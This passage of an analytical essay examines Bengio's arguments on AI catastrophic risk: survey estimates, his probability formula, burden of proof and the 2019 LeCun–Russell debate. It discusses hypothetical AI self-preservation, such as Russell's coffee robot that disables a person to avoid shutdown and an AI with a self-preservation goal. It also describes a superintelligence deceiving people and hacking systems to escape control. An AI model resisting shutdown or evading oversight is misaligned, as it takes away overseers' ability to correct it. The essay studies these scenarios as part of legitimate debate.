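| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It is still a reason for caution, because it would have passed easily without the adjustment.

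The third experiment repeated the question about impact with more people and found no drop. The reported P value implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.42 points. People in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

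The experiments are good evidence about what readers think just after reading, but weaker evidence about the public debate. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about biased software. The experiment also gave headlines to people who would otherwise have read nothing, whereas critics fear that stories about extinction replace others for years.

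Advocates of regulation have a different reason to doubt that talk of extinction attracts attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported an approach based on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, the warnings are less of a distraction than critics fear and less useful for winning public support than Bengio hoped, though heads of government may still respond to them.

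### Money and legislators' time

The warnings could draw government staff, as well as public concern, away from present harms. Suppose an agency has 20 people working on fraud and discrimination by AI systems. If fear of catastrophe leads the government to move eight of them to other work, 12 remain. If the same fear leads it to enlarge the agency to 50 and divide the staff equally between present harms and catastrophic risks, 25 people work on present harms. Bengio's claim that there is no either/or choice is true only in the second case, and surveys of the public can't show which is happening.

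Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to this argument, the talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helping companies turn the conversation to the future, and leading politicians to write laws about future AI. For each of these four effects, they examine whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

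The evidence for most of these steps is thin. Politicians, for instance, have not stopped addressing present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money.

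Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", though they grant that some distraction may occur. For example, a developer worried about present harm might put its effort into removing bias from training data, which would be useless under some models of existential risk.

Their evidence is stronger against a collapse of attention to present harms than against a smaller loss. If funding for AI ethics grew by 10 per cent, it might have grown by 30 per cent without the competition, and data showing growth can't rule that out. California's legislators also spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, time they might have given to present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer. But the paper sets out each premise separately, and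 readers can check them without trusting him.

### Whether ordinary precautions would be enough

The same paper examines two other popular arguments for giving superintelligence less attention. One is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed, recklessness and ignorance. On this view, people have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so they needn't give much attention to scenarios in which machines take over. Swoboda and colleagues answer that nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying the scenarios. They add that if every disaster counts as a human failing when traced back far enough, the argument becomes trivially true and gives no guidance.

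The other argument is that people will have several chances to stop before a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen, until the whole economy ran without human labour. They thought people could reconsider at many points before then.

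Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it could earn money, deceive people and break into computer systems. Much of this argument follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, and it won't persuade a reader who doubts that such a thing is possible. They think it is more promising to stop before one is built, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

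### Who gains from the warnings

In the last of the original 22 questions, a doubter asks whether talk about superhuman AI is "just hype" that serves a clique of experts and a few companies, and adds that even GPT-4 is not very impressive. Bengio replies that he isn't sure superhuman AI is near and hopes it is decades away. But given the rate of progress and the research he knows of, he thinks the missing pieces may well be found within ten years. He says the AI researchers he polled gave answers consistent with this view, and that over 100 professors had signed the May 2023 statement.

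The doubter's view of GPT-4 has held up poorly, since later models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. The poll is weak evidence, because Bengio chose whom to consult. The professors' signatures show that the warning didn't come only from people with AI to sell, though the companies may still gain from it. The warning could be true even if they do, and Bengio spends most of his answer on whether it is true.

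Bengio addresses who benefits in his last sentence, where he says that policies must empower everyone and not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". He acknowledges the doubter's worry here but does not resolve it. Some of his proposals, such as licences and limits on publishing powerful models, could favour large companies that can afford to comply. He would balance them with international organisations and a wider distribution of AI's profits, but those are much harder to achieve than licensing. A government might easily adopt the proposals that protect the leading companies and neglect the rest.

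Swoboda and colleagues are more direct about motives. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the growing fear. They point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the risks of their products, and that a company that frightens the public invites regulation. Unlike warnings about cigarettes, though, a company's warnings about its AI also suggest that the product is powerful, which may well attract investors.

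Companies can also benefit from playing down catastrophic risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wanted attention to go to current problems rather than speculation about the future, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. A company that sells AI might prefer a debate about mislabelled images to one about whether it should be allowed to build its next model. Since companies can benefit from either view, their interests don't show which one is right.

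### The fear of Big Brother

Bengio's doubter also worries that fear of extinction could cause a catastrophe. Authoritarian governments might use that fear to justify total surveillance, with AI watching everyone through "cameras around your neck" and monitoring every keyboard. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom had imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop anybody from destroying civilisation. Bengio mentions "earlier proposals" of this kind but doesn't name Bostrom. Muehlhauser mentions totalitarianism only once, as something that might prevent an intelligence explosion by halting technological development.

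Bengio answers that reducing the risk requires democracy and human rights, because an authoritarian government cares mostly about its own power and has no opposition or courts to correct its mistakes. Its leaders might convince themselves that they would survive an AI accident that killed other people. He adds that democracies already regulate weapons, track large flows of money and restrict human cloning without watching everybody. He would leave most uses of AI alone because they are harmless.

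This is a good reason not to choose authoritarian rule as a protection against AI, but frightened governments might still choose it. A government might also want surveillance for its own sake and use the risk of extinction as an excuse. One of Bengio's proposals also supports the doubter's fear more than he acknowledges. To stop AI from posing as human, he would require people to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online. That would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also give a future government its critics' names.

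The amount of surveillance needed for safety depends on how much computing power it takes to build dangerous AI. The chip controls Bengio proposed in 2024 would not affect most private citizens. But if a home computer were ever enough to build a dangerous system, a government determined to prevent every such system would have to monitor what people did at home.

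## How do they argue from a risk whose probability is unknown?

Muehlhauser and Alexander collect forecasts of when AI will reach human level, but neither says how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Alexander argues instead from the consequences of being wrong. At the end of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he writes that if superintelligence is centuries away and safety research is premature, "little will have been lost", but if it is close, doing the research now is vital.

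This argument works only for modest precautions. Alexander wanted to expand a field that had a few million dollars in funding, which would be worth the money even if the danger were very small. Bengio asks for licences, treaties and limits on access. These are far more burdensome, and a government considering them will want to know how large the danger is.

Rough estimates of the risk already existed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and respondents put the chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. A bad outcome could fall far short of extinction, so the figure is hard to use as an estimate of extinction risk.

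### Bengio's four statements

Bengio thought people would find it easier to judge the steps towards a catastrophe than the catastrophe itself. The poll in his 2023 FAQ therefore has four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in society or regulation:

- **A.** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
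- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D.** Even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

B is misuse and C is loss of control. Readers give each statement a probability, and the risk is approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

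The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the chance that neither does. Bengio gives no probabilities of his own. Suppose a reader chooses PA = 0.5, PB = PC = 0.3 and PD = 0.8. The chance of neither B nor C is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one is 0.51, and the risk is

0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2 = 0.051

or about 5 per cent. The table shows what happens when the reader changes one answer and keeps the others.

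| Answer changed | Lower value | Risk | Higher value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA (0.5) | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 9.2% |
| PB (0.3) | 0 | 3.0% | 1 | 10.0% |
| PD (0.8) | 0.4 | 15.3% | 0.95 | 1.3% |

Preventing all misuse would lower the risk only to 3 per cent, because loss of control could still cause a catastrophe. The answer about defences affects the estimate more, but AI researchers have the least expertise on that question because it depends on vaccines, computer security and policing. Bengio says that answering the poll requires knowledge of several fields besides AI.

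Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a virus designed by AI would more likely fail than work, because so much depends on temperature, sequence and the order of assembly. If Xing persuades a reader, they might raise PD to 0.95, which cuts the risk to about a quarter of its original value.

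### What the formula leaves out

The formula is exact only if B and C are independent once A is true. They probably aren't, since careless companies and easy access would make both more likely. But the error is small. If B and C always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 and the risk 3 per cent. If they never happened together, the chance would be 0.6 and the risk 6 per cent. Any other relationship gives a risk between those two figures.

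Defence is harder to reduce to one number because PD has to cover every attack, whether by a terrorist or by an AI acting on its own. If a reader expects ten independent attacks and thinks society has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, the chance of surviving them all is about 11 per cent. Using 0.11 for PD raises the total risk from 5 to 23 per cent.

The poll also leaves out catastrophes caused by expensive AI. If only the richest companies can build superhuman AI within ten years, statement A is false and that scenario adds nothing to the estimated risk, even though one of those companies could still lose control of its system. And because every statement assumes that regulation stays as it is, someone who expects governments to act could accept the estimate and still predict a safer future.

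Bengio recommends combining many people's answers by averaging each person's final product, not the separate answers, and this method is sound. Suppose two experts both put the chance of B or C at 0.5. An optimist with PA = 0.1 and PD = 0.9 gets a risk of 0.5 per cent, and a pessimist with PA = 0.9 and PD = 0.5 gets 22.5 per cent. The average of these risks is 11.5 per cent. Averaging the experts' answers first and then multiplying gives 7.5 per cent, which is too low because people who expect powerful AI soon may tend to distrust the defences.

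### A thousand times fewer users

In brackets after the formula, Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". Whether this is true depends on how common dangerous users are. If *N* people have access and each has an independent chance *q* of doing what B describes, then

PB = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

| Chance per user | PB with a million users | PB with a thousand users | Reduction |
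|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.095 | 0.0001 | about 950 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | nearly 1 | 0.01 | about 100 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 1 | 0.63 | less than 2 times |

Bengio is right if misuse would be unlikely even with a million users. If a million users would almost certainly include someone who would misuse the AI, the first large cuts in access would barely reduce the risk, because many such people would still have access. His argument that a few violent people are enough to cause disaster fits this second case better. Vetting could make the cuts more effective, since officials would not choose the thousand users at random.

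The overall probability also includes C. As Bengio words it, C depends on what people tell the AI to do, so having fewer users lowers its probability too. But if an AI became dangerously misaligned during training, in its developer's laboratory, the number of users would make no difference. If PC stays at 0.3, cutting PB from 0.095 to 0.0001 lowers the chance of B or C only from 0.37 to 0.30.

### Who has to prove what

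In the 2024 essay, Bengio demands very strong evidence from anyone who sees nothing to worry about, rather than citing a poll. He says many of the reassuring arguments he has heard are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning.

The evidence needed to reject a precaution depends on what the precaution costs relative to the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 0.1 per cent. Someone who starts at 5 per cent would need evidence about 50 times more likely in a world where AI is safe than in one where it is dangerous to get below that line, and an intuition isn't strong enough. But if the precaution costs 100 units, the line is at 10 per cent, and the same person can reject it without any new evidence. Bengio's standard of evidence is therefore reasonable for safety research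 and much more debatable for a long halt to AI development.

Bengio says that decision theory, applied with humility about what we don't know, "leads to the precautionary principle". The mild version of this principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strict version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Decision theory supports the mild version, which takes cost into account, but it supports the strict version only when the possible harm outweighs everything the activity might achieve.

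Bengio uses both versions. He uses the mild one when he asks for research and regulation despite the uncertainty. He comes close to the strict one when he says that a perfectly coordinated humanity could avoid every experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating an uncontrolled AGI, though how close depends on which risks count as trivial.

Some critics put the burden of proof on those who predict disaster. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. A forecast of extinction is hard to test this way. Nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true, and ten safe years wouldn't refute a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance. Bengio's poll partly answers the objection because it breaks the forecast into steps. By June 2033, for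 instance, people should be able to tell whether a midsize company can afford a superhuman AI.

### Unlikely and uncertain

The doubter in Q17 says that rational people should give less weight to uncertain dangers, especially distant ones that nobody can model clearly. On this view, we should "basically" ignore extinction scenarios because they are extremely uncertain. Bengio agrees that uncertainty matters and says it is one reason he cares so much about present harms. But he says the size of the harm matters too, and that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely".

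Being unsure of a probability doesn't make it smaller. The risk of an untested drug is unknown, and no doctor would treat it like a drug that has killed one patient in a million. If someone thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, then for a single decision the chance is 10 per cent. Bengio says that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should investigate the details, not dismiss the scenario.

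His distinction also helps answer the complaint that predictions of catastrophe are short on detail. Any one detailed story about how AI kills everyone is improbable, but there may be many such stories. Twenty independent routes with a 0.5 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 9.5 per cent. Bengio's argument is vulnerable, though, because a vague scenario can make an impossible route look plausible. Uncertainty is a good reason to investigate the routes, but if experts like Xing ruled out eighteen of the twenty, the total would fall to about 1 per cent, which would support the doubter.

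### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they stand to gain or lose an infinite amount if he does. Critics compare the argument about AI risk to Pascal's. If extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. Most people think an argument that leads to this conclusion contains a mistake.

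Bengio answers that the comparison fails because the probability isn't tiny. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 415 million lives, not counting future generations. He adds that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, because AI could cause many lesser disasters that would still be unacceptable.

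Later surveys covered lesser disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent of the experts, and the centralisation of power, picked by 23.5 per cent. These figures don't measure how likely the experts think each risk is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, which Bengio would also count as a catastrophe.

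Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had worried about tiny probabilities long before Bengio. His 2007 essay "Pascal's Mugging" imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The stranger can name a number so large that it outweighs almost any doubt about his powers. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, but he saw an unsolved problem in designing an AI that multiplies probabilities by stakes, since such an AI might hand over the money.

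In 2013 Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning as a basis for work on existential risk. He argued that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's future, another should have a larger chance and deserve the attention instead. MIRI's current leaders are even further from Pascal's reasoning. Its president, Nate Soares, told Scripps News that he considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome. Bengio's reply is close to Yudkowsky's, but he credits nobody for it and could easily have thought of it himself.

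Neither reply completely avoids relying on small probabilities, because one person's effect on the risk may be tiny even if the risk is large. A researcher who lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 83 lives on average, but will almost certainly make no difference. This was a problem for MIRI, which was asking individuals for money and years of work. It is less of a problem for Bengio, who mostly addresses governments, whose decisions might change the risk by whole percentage points.

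### The survey behind the 5 per cent

Bengio dates the survey to December 2023, but it took place in October, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). All 2,778 participants had published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, calls it the largest survey of its kind. Katja Grace, who has criticised the usual argument for AI risk, led the survey.

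Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no limit on when this might happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Among others, who were given a version specifying that people would be unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The general question already covers that case, so it should have produced a figure at least as high. The wording alone could therefore double the median.

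The answers also combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects machines to run the world while people live comfortably might answer 30 per cent but predict almost no deaths. The expected loss of 415 million lives is therefore too high if many respondents had that outcome in mind.

Bengio chose the median, the more cautious of the two averages. In his 2023 poll he had recommended averaging everyone's results, which would give 16.2 per cent here. The advantage of the median is that a few answers of 90 per cent can't raise it much. He also stresses that the respondents were AI researchers, not safety researchers, so they were less likely to have a professional interest in a high number. But his warning about the 2023 poll applies here too, since training neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on pandemics or war.

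Bengio says nobody has a quantitative model of future science and politics, so the choice is between subjective estimates and none at all. He trusts the 5 per cent estimate "to some extent", about as much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, and thinks it shouldn't determine policy alone. He sees it as the intuition of people who know the field. He admits that this intuition has been wrong before, since most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away.

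In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's reliability, which she blames partly on her brief description of the 2022 round.

### The figure published in 2026

The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024, and about 10 per cent replied. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

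The change in the mean is probably the better guide to how far opinion had moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group changes its mind.

The low response rate is a more serious weakness, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent among a Harvard audience before an event on AI risk, though the organisers had also asked about AI that develops "unimpeded". But the comparison with Pascal still fails after allowing for non-response, because the mean for everyone invited in 2024 would be about 1.8 per cent even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero.

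The survey was already more than 18 months old when it came out, and AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Some of them give higher figures. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The three estimates differ in their time periods and conditions, so averaging them would be misleading.

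*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the probability of doom as 20 per cent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 per cent. It draws partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and warns that such estimates use different definitions of doom. If it reports both figures correctly, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 2,000. A chance of 0.01 per cent would still mean an expected loss of 830,000 lives, which is enough to justify some research but perhaps not a treaty.

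*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers don't settle the matter, since they are hardly independent evidence. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about this question and possibly the survey itself.

### When caution counts against delay

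Delaying AI has risks too, so a cautious person has no risk-free option. If AI could protect humanity from pandemics or nuclear war, slowing it down also adds to the risk of extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to the strict precautionary principle in general. Taken literally, the principle forbids every course of action, including regulation, because any of them might do serious harm.

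If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year and advanced AI would remove them, a ten-year delay adds about 1 percentage point of risk. For a reader who got 5.1 per cent from Bengio's formula, the delay makes people safer only if it lowers the danger from AI to about 4.1 per cent or less. That seems achievable if researchers use the ten years well, but a delay that doesn't reduce the danger from AI would leave everyone worse off.

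One of the doubters in the 2023 FAQ raises a related problem, that limiting access to superhuman AI would leave people with fewer safe AIs to fight a rogue one. In terms of the poll, the same measure could lower PB and PC but also lower PD. If limits on access cut the chance of B or C from 0.51 to 0.3 but weakened defences from 0.8 to 0.65, the risk would be

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.0525

which is slightly higher than before. Bengio replies that only systems that nobody has shown to be safe need restrictions, so people could still use safe ones for defence. This works if someone can tell the two apart in time. He also says that people should weigh the pros and cons of any preventative measure, which is the right test but gives up the idea that caution always favours restriction.

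AI researchers draw different conclusions from their estimates. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey said a faster pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower pace and 29 per cent the current one.

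## How did Bengio write for fellow researchers, and did it persuade them?

The doubter in Bengio's 2023 FAQ argues like a machine learning researcher. One of the doubter's objections is that "simply scaling and engineering" won't produce human-level intelligence while "system 2 deep learning" remains an open problem. Bengio had worked on that problem for almost a decade, so the objection draws on his own research. He replies "Very true", and adds that his concern doesn't depend on scaling being enough. A colleague could therefore expect larger models to stop improving and still accept the rest of his argument.

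In 12 of the 23 answers, Bengio starts by agreeing with the doubter, calling the question important or wishing the doubter were right. Many of these openings are only polite. Admitting that he once shared the doubter's view is a bigger concession, because he goes on to say how wrong he now thinks he was. He had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

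Because Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, this admission shows colleagues that they can change their minds without disgrace, but it also gives them a reason to doubt him. His two ranges overlap only at 20 years, so before ChatGPT he would have considered nearly every date he thought likely in June 2023 too early. Since his first range was so far off, his second may be too narrow as well.

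In Bengio's poll, researchers also give their own numerical estimates of the danger before he presents his arguments.

### Whose opinions the authors cite

The list of worried people in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* includes two who worked on AI, Russell and Legg, but its best-known names are Hawking, Gates and Musk. Those three might impress a lay reader, but an AI researcher could object that Hawking was a physicist and that Gates and Musk were businessmen.

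Bengio mentions neither the physicist nor the businessmen in either text. When his doubter says that an AI can simply follow an instruction not to harm people, Bengio points to over a decade of discouraging results in alignment research, reinforcement learning and economics. Economics is relevant because a company that pays its managers according to some measure can't be sure they will pursue what it really wants. In his preamble he also cites Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which colleagues who work on bias would know. Both books are about technology that harms people who are already disadvantaged.

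One reader of Bengio's May 2023 post criticized its appeal to past research. The reader argued that only a few people had worked on alignment in the previous two decades, so their lack of success is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

The acknowledgements in the 2023 FAQ show that Bengio circulated his draft widely. Besides Russell, Critch, Hendrycks and Sourbut, he thanks Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several people who worked or studied at Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal. He also thanks Jan Brauner, a co-author of the survey from which Bengio later took his 5 per cent figure.

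Sasha Luccioni, who is also on the list, studies the bias and energy use of AI systems. Later in 2023 she gave a TED talk called "AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think". Her inclusion shows that Bengio asked for comments from someone who disagreed with him about priorities, but it doesn't show that he convinced her. The 2024 essay has no acknowledgements.

### What he had heard before 2023

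Bengio had known about the arguments for years. A former student recalled on LessWrong that he asked Bengio about the danger of AI after a tutorial at a Canadian AI conference in 2014. Bengio jokingly asked whether he was a journalist, then said, as far as the student could remember, that AI was still very far from raising such concerns.

At about that time Bengio was supervising the master's degree of David Krueger, who later became an AI safety researcher. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio says that Krueger was already very concerned, but that he "didn't really pay too much attention". Bengio thought the danger was far away and that AI would bring many benefits first. A commenter on LessWrong gives Krueger much of the credit for Bengio's later concern. Bengio doesn't thank Krueger in the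 2023 FAQ, though he does in a post two months later.

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and that autumn he took part in a public argument about it. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell and others objected online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves much of what they wrote. Instrumental convergence is another name for Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals. The Next Web (2019) covered the dispute as a debate between "world-renowned AI experts".

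### The coffee robot

Russell described a robot that gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby will switch it off with probability *e*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *e* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. So however small *e* is, the robot resists being switched off, as Alexander's pi-calculating machine does.

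Zador replied that people would retaliate. If pressing the button brings a probability *r* that they destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing yields 1 − *r*, and the robot presses it only when *r* is smaller than *e*. Russell is right about his own model, and Zador is right that a weak robot in the real world would have reason to behave, but a robot that people could not punish would have no such reason.

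LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He argued that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards", and he compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He added that if a machine did go wrong, a second machine built solely to stop it would win. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell answered that this proved his point, because a powerful company had chosen the wrong objective and had to replace it.

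Bengio mostly moderated the discussion. He asked LeCun to answer Russell, summarised both sides, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun had not given that figure, but the suggestion allowed for two people to agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry.

Bengio also answered LeCun on technical grounds. LeCun had proposed that a second AI could set the first one's objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network learns to judge what another produces. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the network learning to satisfy it ends up producing the same kind of output over and over.

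He raised one concern of his own, that "humans can easily do stupid things". He worried that somebody might release a dangerous AI out of greed for power, which wouldn't require superintelligence. So by 2019 he had already considered both of the routes to catastrophe he later wrote about, misuse and loss of control. But he sided with LeCun against the "terminator scenarios" in the media, and said such machines would not exist soon. A later reviewer of the exchange thought hardly anyone had changed their mind.

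Several of LeCun's points reappear as questions in the 2023 FAQ. The doubter says that nobody would build an AI they knew to be unsafe, that safe AIs would outnumber rogue ones, and that planning for machines nobody can yet describe is a waste of time. LeCun had made that last point in 2019, when he wrote that the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio doesn't say that he had LeCun in mind, and other colleagues were making the same objections.

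### What changed his mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post dated 12 August, Bengio (2023) responds to a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never used the word. He had been trying to describe how hard it is to consider that your work might do great harm when you have built a career on the belief that it helps people.

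Bengio writes that in 2019 he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He kept working on system 2 reasoning and thought it was good that somebody else studied safety. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. He shortened his forecast because of this improvement and because he had spent over two years developing a method that might supply the missing reasoning.

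TIME describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Bengio himself describes a slower change that began with an attempt to find fault. He told Lovely that once his timeline shrank, the conclusion followed like "one plus one equals two", since nobody knew how to make AI safe and it might arrive in five years.

Bengio's own history gives reason to doubt that an FAQ can persuade researchers. He had a worried student, read a careful book and watched its author defend one of its main arguments in public, but it was a product that changed his research. The arguments still mattered, because expecting advanced AI sooner would not have alarmed him if he had still believed that people could simply build AI to do what they want. They seem to have persuaded him to act only when he also thought the danger was near.

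In the August post, Bengio asks why researchers he calls "generally rational colleagues" disagree so strongly. He suggests that people, himself included, avoid conclusions that would make their own work look harmful and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. He illustrates the disagreement with an example from machine learning, where several models that fit the same data equally well may make very different predictions about cases the data don't cover. It is sensible to combine those predictions rather than pick one, and he thinks researchers should treat each other's views on AI risk the same way. On this view, people who are certain of doom make the same mistake as people who dismiss the danger as science fiction.

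He also recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi gave a 10 per cent chance of happening. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should be careful about what they claim, as Fermi was, but that decisions require Szilard's kind of caution.

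The psychological explanation doesn't favour either side. A sceptic could answer that someone who has spent his life on AI has a motive to believe it is powerful enough to end the world. Bengio was less gentle in speech than in writing. When Lovely mentioned critics who call the danger speculative, Bengio answered, "I think it's dishonest", arguing that nobody can gather statistics on extinctions that haven't happened. He added that he understood why some colleagues were uneasy about arguments without numbers.

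### Writing for governments

By July 2024 Bengio was also writing for lawmakers. Six of the exchanges in the 2023 FAQ mention reinforcement learning, but the 2024 essay never does. Instead, Bengio refers to the AI summits in Britain and Seoul, the G7 principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the American aviation regulator. He still uses technical arguments, such as the one about loopholes in safety instructions, but he often refers the reader to the international report for details. This makes the essay easier for a minister to follow, but a researcher who wants to check a technical claim, such as one about reward tampering, has to look elsewhere.

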